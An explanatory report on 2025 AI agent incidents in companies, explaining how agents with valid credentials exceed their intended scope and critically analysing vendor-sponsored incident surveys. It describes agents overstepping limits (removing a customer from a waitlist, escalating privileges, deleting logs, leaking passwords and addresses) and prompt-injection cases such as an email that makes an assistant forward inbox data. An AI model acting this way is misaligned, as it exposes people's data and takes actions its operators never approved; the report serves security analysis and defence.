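# AI agent incidents in companies in 2025: exposed data, disrupted operations and agents that could not be stopped

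## How an agent can do harm without breaking an access rule

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools, with limited human direction. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text, an agent can also open files, query databases, send messages and change settings in business systems. In 2025 many companies gave agents working credentials (the keys, passwords or tokens that prove an identity to a system and carry its permissions), and some of those agents exposed data or disrupted work.

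An agent can do something that nobody in the company wanted without any break-in. Every login can be valid, and every permission check can work exactly as administrators configured it. This can happen because access controls examine only some of an agent's parts.

### The parts of an agent

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* lists three core components of an agent: a language model that picks each next step, outside functions (tools) that the agent uses to act, and text instructions that define how it should behave. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, adds memory, external data sources and privileges to act on other systems. The agent gets these privileges through its credentials.

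*AI Agent Incidents*, an article by Kiteworks, a company that sells data-access controls, gives the case of an agent that drafts replies to customers using an account that can also read their financial records. Suppose a support worker asks the agent to answer a customer whose parcel is late.

1. The agent's software assembles one long text for the model: the company's standing instructions, the worker's request, descriptions of the available tools and any relevant notes from memory.
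2. The model produces a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and its inputs, such as a customer lookup and a customer number. Nothing outside the agent has happened yet.
3. The software sends the call to the customer database, together with the agent's credential.
4. The database checks that the credential is genuine and that the account may read the record. If both hold, it returns the record.
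5. The software adds the record to the model's text, and the model produces another call. The loop repeats until a final call saves a draft reply in the helpdesk system.

Only that final call changes anything in a business system, but a refund or a deletion would go through the same steps. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the loop in general terms and notes that an agent may fetch tools and data for the model many times within one job. Many agents connect through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to outside tools. The protocol relies on an older standard, OAuth, for issuing access tokens.

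*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes a system in which a planner turns the user's task into tool calls, and the resources that receive those calls enforce their own access control. In the parcel example, the database receives a credential and a request for a record, but not why the agent is requesting it or what the support worker asked for.

### Instruction, intention and permission

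OpenAI's *Building agents* defines an agent by its instructions (what it should do), its guardrails (what it should not do) and its tools (what it can do). In practice, it is easy to confuse what an agent should do with what it can do, because people tend to assume that an agent with a narrow job has narrow powers.

The customer-reply agent might be instructed to draft a reply using the customer's record. The company wants it to read only the message, the order and the delivery status, and this is the agent's intended scope. The company may never have written down that payment history is off limits, because no one expected a reply about parcels to involve it. The agent's granted permissions are what the database configuration allows, and they cover the whole customer record, including bank details.

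An agent can follow an instruction in a way the user did not intend, even when credentials are not involved. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. It completed the task by a method the user had not approved, and it could not undo the removal.

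Access control checks only whether an action is permitted. Companies can try to write their intentions into it, but the details are often lost between the written policy and its enforcement. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) shows this with an example about email. A user allows an agent to send one particular summary to one person, Alice. The written policy records both the content and the recipient correctly, but the system then issues a credential that carries only a general permission to send mail. If the agent now writes to Bob, the mail service accepts the credential and delivers the message. Every component has applied its own rule correctly, but the credential did not include the user's restriction.

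Access control has a further limit even when the agent needs the data. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a gate that allows or denies access but does not control what happens to the data afterwards. In the paper's example, a coding agent needs a secret key to upload software to one destination, but once it has the key, the gate cannot restrict it to that use. Similarly, the customer-reply agent would need to read the payment record if it had to look up a refund. The same read permission would let it copy the bank account number into a draft, even though the task does not require that.

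### Three ways the customer-reply agent can go wrong

Suppose the agent, while working on the late parcel, also opens the customer's payment history and mentions in the draft that two of her invoices are overdue. No one has attacked the company, and the database log shows an ordinary, permitted read. This is a scope violation, because the agent acted within its granted permissions but outside its intended scope. *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives a milder example in which a procurement agent that should only suggest vendors emails a supplier to request a quote. The causes it lists include ambiguous instructions and the way agents split a goal into steps, some of which no human approved.

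The Cloud Security Alliance applies "scope violation" to an agent that exceeds its task, its authority or its access boundaries, so the term can also cover actions that the agent's permissions did not allow. These differ technically from permitted actions because access controls normally stop them. If the customer-reply agent sends a request to the payroll system, where its account has no rights, the payroll system refuses the request and logs the denial.

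An agent can do harm by exceeding its permissions only when a control fails. The Australian Signals Directorate describes one such failure, in which a system checks an agent's rights once at start-up and then relies on that stale approval for every later request. The line between permitted and forbidden actions is also less clear when an agent can influence permissions. The Cloud Security Alliance gives the hypothetical example of an agent that resolves IT tickets and escalates its own privileges while trying to fix a fault. If administrators had given its account the power to change privileges, the escalation would be a permitted action. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) uses the term "gatekeeping" for a related arrangement, in which an agent has no direct access to sensitive data but can approve someone else's access, which a conventional review of the agent's permissions may well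 miss.

An outsider can also cause harm through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in content that an agent reads so that the agent follows them as if its user had given them. For example, a customer's email might contain hidden instructions to add other customers' payment details to the agent's reply. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks for language-model software, describes an assistant that summarises a person's email through a connector that can also send messages. A malicious email induces the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker.

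The person making the request can also be an employee with few access rights. In a scenario from the Australian guidance, someone outside the privileged IT group asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that is tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who has fewer.

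To the database, the agent's unprompted look at the overdue invoices and the read triggered by a hidden instruction are identical, because both use the same credential and receive the same approval. But the remedies partly differ. Making the model better at resisting injected instructions would hinder the attacker but would not stop the agent from looking at the invoices unprompted. Removing the account's right to read financial records would prevent both, but the agent could then no longer help with billing questions, which partly explains why companies leave the access in place.

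### Why agents hold more access than a task needs

Under the long-standing security principle of least privilege, each account should have only the permissions its job requires. Agents tend to start with far more than that, largely because they rarely get an identity built for them. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, they often run on shared credentials, inherited permissions or access delegated by their creator. An agent using a support manager's login can open whatever the manager can. OWASP describes a similar problem with service accounts, which are logins that belong to software rather than a person. In its example, a tool meant to read one user's documents connects through a privileged account that can reach all users' files.

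The access an agent inherits is broad because companies designed it for people. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces the ideal of granting permissions for each task to Saltzer and Schroeder, two computer scientists writing in 1975. It explains that enterprises settled for permissions by role because nobody could reconfigure a person's access for every task. A support manager who handles complaints in the morning and refunds in the afternoon has a role that covers both, and the company relies on the manager's judgement, training and fear of dismissal to keep each task within bounds. An agent given this role receives all of its permissions, even for a job that may need only a tenth of them.

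Ready-made tools can also give an agent functions it does not need. OWASP gives the example of a developer who wants an agent to read documents and picks a connector that can also modify and delete them. It calls the wider problem excessive agency and separates three causes: unneeded functions, unneeded permissions, and freedom to take high-impact actions without a person's approval. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list of LLM risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

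An agent can also accumulate access after deployment. Kiteworks describes a hypothetical coding assistant that starts with read access to source code. Another team gives it access to the ticketing system, and it later gets access to design documents and then to the customer support inbox so that it can draft replies. Each grant is reasonable, but after six months no one has reviewed the agent's total access. Kiteworks sells a product for this problem, but the example is plausible even without statistics.

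Even a careful administrator would struggle to set the right limits for an agent, because its task is hard to specify in advance. Booth and colleagues asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions may not be fully predictable at deployment. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a request to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a system for managing software projects. The ideal permission would cover only that page and its comment box, but the administrator cannot know this until the request arrives, and the ideal permission changes when the user next asks for a summary of the issue. Zhou and Zhang add that an agent may discover which resource it needs only after looking at intermediate results.

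Administrators grant agents broad access and plan to narrow it later, but "that day rarely comes", says Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, in Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*. He says companies struggle to set the limits of a new agent's job and are reluctant to disturb a workflow that has already proved useful. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) attributes the broad access to the product itself, since an agent's value lies in flexible execution and developers therefore give it many tools and credentials at the outset.

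Researchers disagree about how far this is unavoidable. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping* argues that the old compromise is no longer justified, because an agent's task arrives as machine-readable text and software could compute a fitting set of permissions when someone assigns the task. *Authorization Architectures* is more cautious about deriving permissions from a written task, because the description can be ambiguous and a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended. The second argument seems harder to answer, since a system that derives permissions from text inherits some of the text's weaknesses.

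### Why the same excess matters less in a fixed program

Companies gave ordinary software too much access long before agents arrived. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* cites an analysis of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated scripts that build and test software), which found that 99.8% had more privileges than they needed. According to the paper, one reason the excess lasts is that those who hold it never use most of it.

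Suppose the company had instead bought a conventional program that answers customers by looking up a delivery date and inserting it into a template. With the same account, this program would have the same right to read financial records. It would never read them, because its code contains no step that does so, and an auditor could confirm this by inspecting the code. The unneeded permission would be a risk only if someone broke in. A thief who stole the credential would gain everything the account can reach, and an attacker who found a serious flaw in the program might too.

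Christodorescu and colleagues contrast agents with phone apps. An app performs a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can declare the permissions it needs and an analyst can check them against the code. An agent offers no such assurance because, they write, "there is no program", only a request in ordinary language that can change from one minute to the next. The model decides the steps as it goes, and it might take any action its credential permits. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* cites a test across 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked a more privileged tool than the job required in over 30% of cases.

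Permissions can also combine in ways that no one examined. *A Theory of Least Autonomy* describes agents that read an output, transform it, write it somewhere else and trigger another process, though each permission looks harmless on its own. The customer-reply agent, for example, can read financial records and save drafts. If a colleague later configures the helpdesk to send drafts automatically, the agent can disclose financial records to people outside the company, even though no administrator explicitly gave it that power. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user authorises the purchase of one item, and the agent in charge delegates the job to two other agents with a limit of one item each. Each stays within its limit, but the company ends up with two items.

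Access controls will not stop an agent that misuses access it legitimately holds, so the company needs a kill switch, a prepared way to quickly end the agent's activity and access. The Australian guidance recommends that people be able to interrupt an agent mid-task, and Kiteworks advises companies to have a tested kill switch before they deploy agents more widely.

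## What the surveys counted as an incident, and how many organisations reported one

Nearly all the evidence on how often agents cause incidents inside companies comes from surveys. IT and security staff answer on behalf of their employer, and the incident rate is the share who report at least one event that fits the question's description. A leaked customer database and a draft email sent to the wrong colleague may therefore count equally.

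Companies that sell security or access products paid for most of these surveys. SailPoint (2025), which sells software for managing identities and access, published an early one in May. NeuralTrust, which published *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026), sells security software for agents. Zenity, which sells a security platform for agents, paid for the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) survey reported in *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). Token Security, which sells controls for software identities, paid for a second CSA survey, announced five days later (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Gravitee, whose products manage the interfaces through which programs exchange data (APIs), surveyed technology executives.

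Three later surveys cover what respondents reported in 2026. The research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) conducted one for the API security company Cequence Security, which announced the results in *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026). Salt Security's research arm, Salt Labs, reported another in *AI and API Security Trends 2026 (H2)* (2026). Help Net Security reported the results of the third, from Illumio.

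| Survey | Field dates | Respondents | What respondents reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SailPoint | Published May 2025 | 353 IT professionals with security responsibilities | Agents "have taken unintended actions" | 80% |
| NeuralTrust | August–September 2025 | 160 or 164 security and data leaders | "A security incident related to AI agents" | 19.5% |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | September and November 2025 | 445 IT and security professionals | A security incident involving an agent in the past year; agents exceeding "intended permissions" | 47% had an incident; 53% saw permissions exceeded |
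| Gravitee | December 2025 | 750 technology executives, US and UK | A security or privacy incident "experienced or suspected" in the past 12 months | 88% |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | January 2026 | 418 IT and security professionals | At least one agent-related incident in the past 12 months | 65% |
| EMA for Cequence Security | Published August 2026 | 202 IT and security leaders, firms with 1,000 or more staff | An agent action outside its "intended scope" | 65% |
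| Salt Security | Published October 2026 | Over 380 security and technology professionals | An action the organisation "did not intend, expect, or explicitly authorize", past 12 months | 49.8%, confirmed or suspected |
| Illumio, in Help Net Security | Published October 2026 | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | An AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year | About 75% |

Accounts of Gravitee's research give the number of respondents as either 750 or 919. According to Shadow AI Watch, these are two separate samples in one report. In December 2025, the research firm Opinion Matters surveyed 750 chief technology officers and technology vice-presidents, 500 in the US and 250 in the UK. The other sample was 919 strategic leaders and technical staff. The 88% figure almost certainly comes from the 750 executives, because Gravitee's own announcement mentions only them, although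 Shadow AI Watch gives the figure straight after describing both samples.

The survey for Token Security matches 2025 most closely, because respondents in January 2026 reported on the previous 12 months. Zenity's respondents answered in two rounds during the autumn, so their "past year" includes part of 2024. SailPoint's figure has no start date and covers anything that happened up to the spring of 2025, when many companies had only just begun using agents.

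### The kinds of harm that respondents reported

The survey for Token Security has the fullest breakdown of harm. The Cloud Security Alliance's announcement gives three of the categories, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* adds the other two. The percentages are shares of the organisations that had an incident, not of everyone surveyed. The announcement implies this when it states that no respondent reported zero material business impact, which could not be true of the 35% who had no incident.

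Multiplying by the incident rate gives the share of all respondents. For data exposure, that share is 0.65 × 0.61 = 0.3965, or about 40%.

| Harm | Share of organisations with an incident | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Data exposure | 61% | 40% |
| Operational disruption | 43% | 28% |
| Unintended actions in business processes | 41% | 27% |
| Financial loss | 35% | 23% |
| Delays in customer-facing or internal services | 31% | 20% |

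The middle column adds up to 211%, so an affected organisation reported about two kinds of harm on average. Some of these harms probably came from the same event, since an agent that disrupts an order system will also delay deliveries and cost money. The label "data exposure" does not show how widely the data spread, and a respondent could reasonably apply it to a file that one unauthorised colleague saw.

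Every affected organisation in the survey for Token Security reported a material impact, which is odd. Of the 65% of EMA's respondents whose agents had gone out of scope, fewer than half reported measurable impact, and the rest had caught a near-miss in time. Respondents in the Token Security survey may have counted an event as an incident only if it had done damage. The questionnaire may also have steered them towards naming a harm. If it did, the shares in the table are somewhat too high.

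SailPoint's categories describe what the agents did, and not what it cost the company. Help Net Security's *AI agents have access to key data across the enterprise* (2025) lists them most clearly:

- 39% of respondents said agents had accessed unauthorised systems.
- 33% said agents had accessed inappropriate or sensitive data.
- 32% said agents had enabled the download of sensitive data.
- 31% said agents had shared data inappropriately.

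A further 23% said that someone had tricked their agents into revealing access credentials, and 16% said that agents had ordered something inappropriately, according to CFO Dive.

It is less clear which companies SailPoint's 80% covers. SailPoint reported that 82% of organisations used agents and that 80% of companies said their agents had taken unintended actions. If the 80% is a share of all the companies surveyed, almost 98% of those with agents reported unintended actions. If it is a share of only the companies with agents, about 66% of all those surveyed did. The second reading is more plausible, because a company without agents could hardly have answered the question.

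In Salt's survey, 49.8% of respondents confirmed or suspected an unintended action by an agent. Of that group, 53.9%, or about 27% of everyone surveyed, said it involved an external API call or transaction, meaning that the agent contacted a system outside the company. More than four in ten of the same group, or at least a fifth of the full sample, said an agent had modified or deleted data, according to ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*. ITmedia's *AIエージェントを「追えない、止められない」 約半数が経験する“暴走”、浮上する3つの盲点*, a Japanese report on the same survey, also lists access to data that the agent should not have reached. In Illumio's survey, which used similar categories, about a quarter of respondents had an agent connect to a system without security approval, about a quarter had one reach data it should not have seen, and about a quarter had one start an action nobody had approved.

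NeuralTrust's breakdown is based on too few cases to be very reliable. It attributes 68% of incidents to prompt injection and 61% to leaks of sensitive data, and gives 164 respondents as the base. But only 32 of those respondents (19.5%) had said they had an incident. The report is also inconsistent about unauthorised actions by agents, which make up 52% of incidents in its text and 3% in its chart.

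### Why the rates run from 19.5% to 88%

The surveys' figures differ partly because some include suspected incidents. Gravitee counted incidents that executives had "experienced or suspected", and Salt also combined confirmed and suspected events. *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026), from Teleport, a company that sells access controls for infrastructure, reports the two separately. In it, 35% of respondents had confirmed an AI-related incident and another 24% only suspected one, for a total of about 60%. If Gravitee's 88% split in the same proportion, about 52% of its respondents had a confirmed incident, close to the 47% in the survey for Zenity. The comparison is rough because Teleport asked about AI in general, but it suggests that including suspected incidents could account for a large part of the gap between the Gravitee and Zenity figures.

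The questions also set different thresholds. An unintended action can range from booking the wrong meeting room to deleting a database, while a security incident normally means that someone judged the event serious enough to record or investigate. In the survey for Zenity, which included both kinds of question, 53% of respondents said that agents exceeded their intended permissions and 47% reported a security incident. Illumio's threshold was lower still, since its 75% includes "warning signs".

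One of the loosest definitions produced the highest rate. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) describes a survey of 600 chief information security officers (CISOs) by the security company Trellix. Over the previous year, 95% of their companies had at least one insider incident linked to an agent or similar software. Any link counted, and the figure doesn't measure severity. On average, respondents attributed only 28% of their insider incidents to AI or autonomous systems, and the rest to careless or malicious people.

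The choice of respondents matters at least as much. NeuralTrust's low rate partly reflects who answered, since 46% of its respondents had not started using agents and could hardly have had an agent incident. Another 40% were running pilots, and only 14% had agents in production or were scaling them up. If all 32 incidents happened at the 54% of organisations that had at least begun a pilot, the rate among them was about 36%. According to the report's summary, 72% of organisations "have implemented or are scaling" agents, but its detailed answers contradict this.

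Some companies run far more agents. ITPro's *88% of UK firms have had an "agentic security incident"* reports a ServiceNow poll of cybersecurity leaders in which 51% of firms ran between 100 and 999 agents and 38% ran 1,000 or more. The match with Gravitee's 88% is a coincidence, as the polls differ in date, sponsor and question. But a high rate should be expected among firms with this many agents. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent has a 1% chance of causing an incident in a year, independently of the others. A company with 10 agents then has about a 10% chance of at least one incident, and a company with 100 agents has about a 63% chance. A survey that records only whether an organisation has had any incident will therefore show rising rates as companies add agents, even if the agents become no more dangerous.

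Respondents' jobs may also have affected the results. Gravitee surveyed chief technology officers and vice-presidents, who hear about incidents second-hand, while the CSA surveys went to IT and security professionals more broadly. It is unclear whether surveying executives raised or lowered Gravitee's figure. They may never learn of small incidents that engineers fix quickly, but they may also count more events as incidents because they have a vaguer idea of what qualifies.

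### The influence of the sponsors

A company that sells security for AI agents benefits when customers believe that agents are dangerous and that their current controls are inadequate. It can influence a survey without changing any answers, by choosing a broad definition of an incident, leaving out the option "no significant impact", recruiting companies that use agents heavily, or putting the most alarming result in the headline.

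The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) discloses who sponsored its two surveys. Token Security financed one and Zenity the other, and each sponsor wrote its questionnaire with CSA's analysts. CSA collected and analysed the responses itself, which is better than leaving the analysis to the sponsor. But the sponsors still influenced the questions, which largely determine what the percentages can mean. SailPoint used an outside firm, Dimensional Research, which it describes as independent.

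Sponsors often draw conclusions that go further than the data. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), sponsored by Zenity, reports that 53% of respondents said agents exceeded their intended permissions "occasionally or sometimes", and 8% said this never happened. The other 39% are unaccounted for; some may have chosen "often", and others may not have known. Zenity's chief executive nevertheless described scope violations as routine "for 9 in 10 organizations", apparently by counting everyone who had not said "never".

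Gravitee's announcement has a similar arithmetic problem. It estimates that large firms in the US and UK run 3 million agents and that 47% of these are neither actively monitored nor secured. That would be 1.41 million agents, but the announcement gives the figure as "more than 1.5 million ungoverned AI agents".

Still, sponsorship does not determine the result. NeuralTrust sells agent security, yet it published the lowest incident rate in the table. It warned that the low rate reflected limited deployment and was "the calm before acceleration". This explanation suits a security vendor, but the breakdown of the sample suggests that NeuralTrust was right about limited deployment.

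### How precise the percentages are

The usual margin of error for a percentage depends on the share who gave an answer, p, and on the number of respondents, n. For 95% confidence, the formula is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). In the survey for Token Security, p is 0.65 and n is 418:

1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 418) ≈ 0.046

The margin of error is about 4.6 percentage points, so the true rate would lie between roughly 60% and 70%. Smaller samples have wider margins, about 6.6 points for EMA's 65% of 202 respondents and about 6.1 for NeuralTrust's 19.5%. Breakdowns are also less precise than a survey's overall results because they use only part of the sample. The 61% who reported data exposure are a share of about 272 affected organisations, so the margin is nearly 6 points. A few of the smallest results rest on a handful of answers. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the 4% of EMA's respondents who most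 often first learned of an agent's misbehaviour from a customer or partner were seven organisations.

This calculation assumes that the researchers drew respondents at random from the population they wanted to describe. None of the researchers claims to have done this. SailPoint invited people with the right job responsibilities and reported on the 353 who qualified and finished. CSA collected its answers online from people in organisations of various sizes and locations. People who chose to respond may differ from those who ignored the invitation, and the calculation does not account for that difference.

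The resulting error can be large. Suppose that security staff who have dealt with an agent incident are twice as likely to complete a questionnaire about such incidents as staff who have not. If 48% of all companies had had an incident, the survey would then find 65%. This 17-point overestimate is nearly four times the stated margin of error. Sending the questionnaire to ten times as many people would shrink the margin to about 1.4 points but would not reduce the overestimate.

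Other errors make the reported rate too low. Respondents can report only the incidents they know about, and just 16% in the survey for Zenity were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents. In Illumio's survey, 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. A security team could also look at the log entry for the customer-reply agent's unprompted read of the overdue invoices and see nothing wrong.

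CSA found an incident rate of 47% in the autumn of 2025 and 65% in January 2026. Most of the increase probably reflects how the surveys differed rather than a sharp rise in incidents. If both samples were random, chance alone would be very unlikely to produce an 18-point gap, but the surveys had different sponsors, questionnaires and respondents, and the periods they asked about overlap heavily.

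### Whether any survey isolates permitted actions

To measure the problem in the previous section, a survey would ideally count separately the incidents in which every credential was valid and every access control worked as configured. None of the surveys above does this. Their questions are about what the organisation intended or approved, so their counts combine agents that misused access they had with agents that got past a restriction.

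In the survey for Zenity, the phrase "intended permissions" is ambiguous. It could cover both the customer-reply agent opening bank details that its account can already read and an agent raising its own privileges. EMA combined these two cases in a single answer, which TechInformed describes as an action outside an agent's "intended scope or authorized access". Salt's wording is broader still, because it covers actions that pass every technical check but that nobody explicitly authorised. Much of what an agent does in a normal day would fit that description.

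Some respondents said that an agent had accessed, downloaded or shared sensitive data. A database returns no records when it denies a request, so the agent must have had permission to reach the data, unless a control failed or the agent found a way around it. Many of these events, and perhaps most, therefore probably took place within granted permissions, but the surveys cannot show how many.

The closest measurement comes from a survey by 1Password, which sells password and credential management. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) reports that 1Password surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms in May and June 2026. Among developers who use agents, 33% said their company had suffered a breach or security incident tied to overprivileged non-human identities, meaning software accounts with more access than they needed. One respondent,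 who ran IT operations at a mid-sized company, described an incident in which no control failed, but an agent pulled data from the wrong system because its permissions were too broad. The resulting reports were inaccurate, and the staff took some time to trace the mistake.

The 33% is still an imperfect measure of agent incidents, because non-human identities include ordinary service accounts as well as agents, and an attacker who steals an overprivileged account also causes an incident tied to it. 1Password found that agents at about four in ten organisations could reach data they were not approved to access. Permissions broader than intended make such incidents possible, but the finding does not show that any agent used them.

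A survey that asks whether an agent has done something unwanted could easily be improved by also asking whether the access controls allowed the action as configured, and whether anyone outside the company had manipulated the agent. Few respondents can trace what their agents do, so many would have to answer "don't know", but that would also be useful information.

### How the figures change in retelling

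EMA found that 29% of all 202 respondents had an out-of-scope action with measurable impact and another 36% had a near-miss, which together make up the 65%. The original wording, "65% … including 29%", is easy to misread as 29% of the 65%. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) made this mistake when it wrote that "of those" 29% saw measurable impact, and Compare the Cloud's *Enterprises Trust Their AI Agents Are Scoped Correctly. Two-Thirds Haven't Actually Checked* made it too. Their reading would mean that only 19% of the companies surveyed suffered any impact, and that about a third of those whose agents misbehaved had neither an impact nor a near-miss.

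Cequence's announcement also lists data exposure, financial loss, operational disruption and reputational damage after the 29% figure. According to TechInformed, EMA offered these as examples within a single answer option and did not break the impacts down by type, so the survey does not show how many companies had data exposed or how many lost money.

Other changes tend to make the results sound firmer. Salt asked about actions that an organisation did not intend, expect or explicitly authorise, and combined confirmed cases with suspected ones. The heading on Salt's own page says only that half of organisations "have had an AI do something they did not authorize". A later release, Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026), describes firms as "reporting AI-related security breaches and data leaks" and does not mention suspected cases in its opening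 summary. NeuralTrust asked about a "security incident" but printed the result beside the word "breach", which usually means someone gained access to protected data. The OODA Loop article *As AI grows smarter, your identity security must too* correctly cites SailPoint's 82% for the use of agents but reports unintended actions at "nearly 9 out of 10" companies, apparently in place of SailPoint's 80%.

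A survey can itself be recorded as an incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a public monitor that collects news about AI incidents and hazards, though it says the entries do not represent its official views. In July 2025 the monitor logged SailPoint's survey under the title *AI Agents Cause Security Incidents and Raise Corporate Risk Concerns* (2025). The entry's summary, labelled "AI generated", rewords the survey's unintended actions as "unexpected behaviors" that included "sensitive data breaches".

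The OECD's *Heightened Security Risks in AI Agent Adoption* (2025) is an earlier entry in the monitor for the same survey, from the day of SailPoint's announcement. Its explanations are inconsistent. One classifies the news as a hazard because no actual harm had been reported, while another, for an article in the French outlet 01net, treats the same percentages as evidence of actual incidents. In 2026 the monitor added an entry for another such survey, on API security incidents, the OECD's *AI Agent Deployment Drives Surge in API Security Incidents* (2026). A researcher who counted entries without reading them would record these surveys as separate events, although they contain no identifiable company, agent or date.

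### The case for taking the surveys seriously

Despite these faults, the surveys found similar problems. In the SailPoint, CSA, Salt and Illumio surveys, which had different sponsors, questions and respondents, a substantial share of respondents reported agents reaching or exposing data they should not have. Unwanted changes to systems and business processes also recur. The questionnaires may explain part of this similarity, since respondents can choose only from the answers a sponsor offers and the sponsors share the same worries. But Gravitee and Cequence sell API products while SailPoint sells identity management, and their respondents are unlikely to have all invented similar problems.

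The stricter measures also vary less than the headline rates. In EMA's survey, 29% reported measurable impact, and 35% of Teleport's respondents had a confirmed AI-related incident. In 1Password's survey, 33% of developers who use agents reported an incident tied to excess access. NeuralTrust's rate among organisations that had at least begun a pilot was about 36%. The rate in the survey for Zenity was higher, at 47%. These figures measure different things, so the closeness of the first four may be partly coincidence. Still, they suggest that such incidents are not rare among companies that use agents.

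Public reports of incidents are no better a source than the surveys. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (2026), Ehud Halamish and Vladimir Tokarev of the security company Cyera examined 7,246 publicly reported AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, using the OECD's monitor among other sources. They verified 344 as relevant to enterprises, and in 188 of those an autonomous system caused harm without any attacker. For January to November 2025, they found only 27 publicly reported cases. In the survey for Token Security, which covers most of the same months, about 272 of 418 organisations said they had had an incident.

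Exaggeration by respondents and the low threshold for an incident could both explain some of that difference, but companies also have little reason to publicise incidents. If an AI support agent mentions one customer's unpaid invoices in an email to another, the company may apologise, narrow the agent's access and tell no one else. The security manager who dealt with it could still report "data exposure" in an anonymous survey.

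## How agents with valid access expose sensitive data

Suppose an AI support agent mentions one customer's unpaid invoices to another customer. The agent has retrieved more data than its task needed, mixed that data into its working text, and put the result where an unauthorised person could read it.

### The path of an exposure

Suppose a manager asks the customer-reply agent to summarise the week's delivery complaints for the courier company. The agent opens the full record of each customer who complained, including payment history. Several of these customers have stopped paying their bills, and the agent adds this to the summary as background. It then saves the summary in a folder that the company shares with the courier.

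| Step | Check that passes | Missing check that would have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving the records | The database confirms that the agent's account may read customer records | Does a delivery summary need payment history? |
| Combining them | No check takes place | Does the new text keep the restrictions on the records it came from? |
| Saving the summary | The document system confirms that the account may write to the folder | May everyone who can open the folder see payment history? |

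The combining step is the easiest to overlook because it happens inside the text that the model works on, where a delivery date and a debt both appear as ordinary text. The database restricts who may open a payment record, but that restriction does not apply to copies of the record's contents. The document system therefore cannot detect that part of the summary came from restricted records. Some companies scan outgoing text for patterns such as card numbers. Such a scanner would probably catch a copied account number, but it could easily miss a sentence saying that several customers are behind on their payments.

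Agents can also copy sensitive data to places that are less visible than a shared folder. Developers often set up an agent's software to log the full text sent to the model so that they can trace errors later. If the agent handles payment records, the log will contain copies of them, and everyone who maintains the software may be able to read them. Outside services receive data too. If the agent searches the web for a customer's name and debts, the search company receives both, and if another company hosts the model, that company receives all the text sent to the model.

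### Over-broad retrieval

When an agent looks up a delivery date, its tool may return the entire record, all of which goes into the model's context. A support worker doing the same lookup would read that one field and ignore the rest. Search tools can also return documents the task doesn't require, because they select documents by how well they match a request.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, can read the emails and files that its user can read. Suppose that years ago someone saved a salary spreadsheet in a folder open to all staff, and the salaries stayed private only because nobody noticed the file. An employee now asks Copilot to estimate what a project will cost, and the answer includes her colleagues' salaries. The access check passes because she has always had the right to open that file.

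Coding assistants can also retrieve more data than a task needs. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that an assistant could not find a configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the variables stored on the computer instead and leaked live passwords. The account probably comes from NordLayer, a company that sells network security, and it relies partly on the assistant's own admission. Logs would be better evidence, because a model can convincingly confess to something it did not do.

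People can object when an agent retrieves too much of their data, even if no one else sees it. Ma (2026) reports in *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* that one Meta employee said Muse, the company's agent, had reminded her to answer a message from her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Although the reminder went to her own phone, she was alarmed that the agent had access to the message at all.

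When an agent with valid access exposes sensitive data, it normally stays within its granted permissions. The failure is a scope violation, which a check comparing each read with the task would have prevented.

### Output to the wrong audience

An agent can also retrieve exactly the data it needs and then show it to the wrong person. The agent Muse reportedly gave a seller's home address to a buyer and arranged a pickup without the seller's knowledge (Sataua, 2026, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*). It is reasonable to use an address to arrange a pickup, but the seller had not agreed to disclose his.

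Here too, the agent usually stays within its permissions, since it is allowed to read the source and write to the destination. But nothing checks whether the people at the destination are allowed to see what came from the source.

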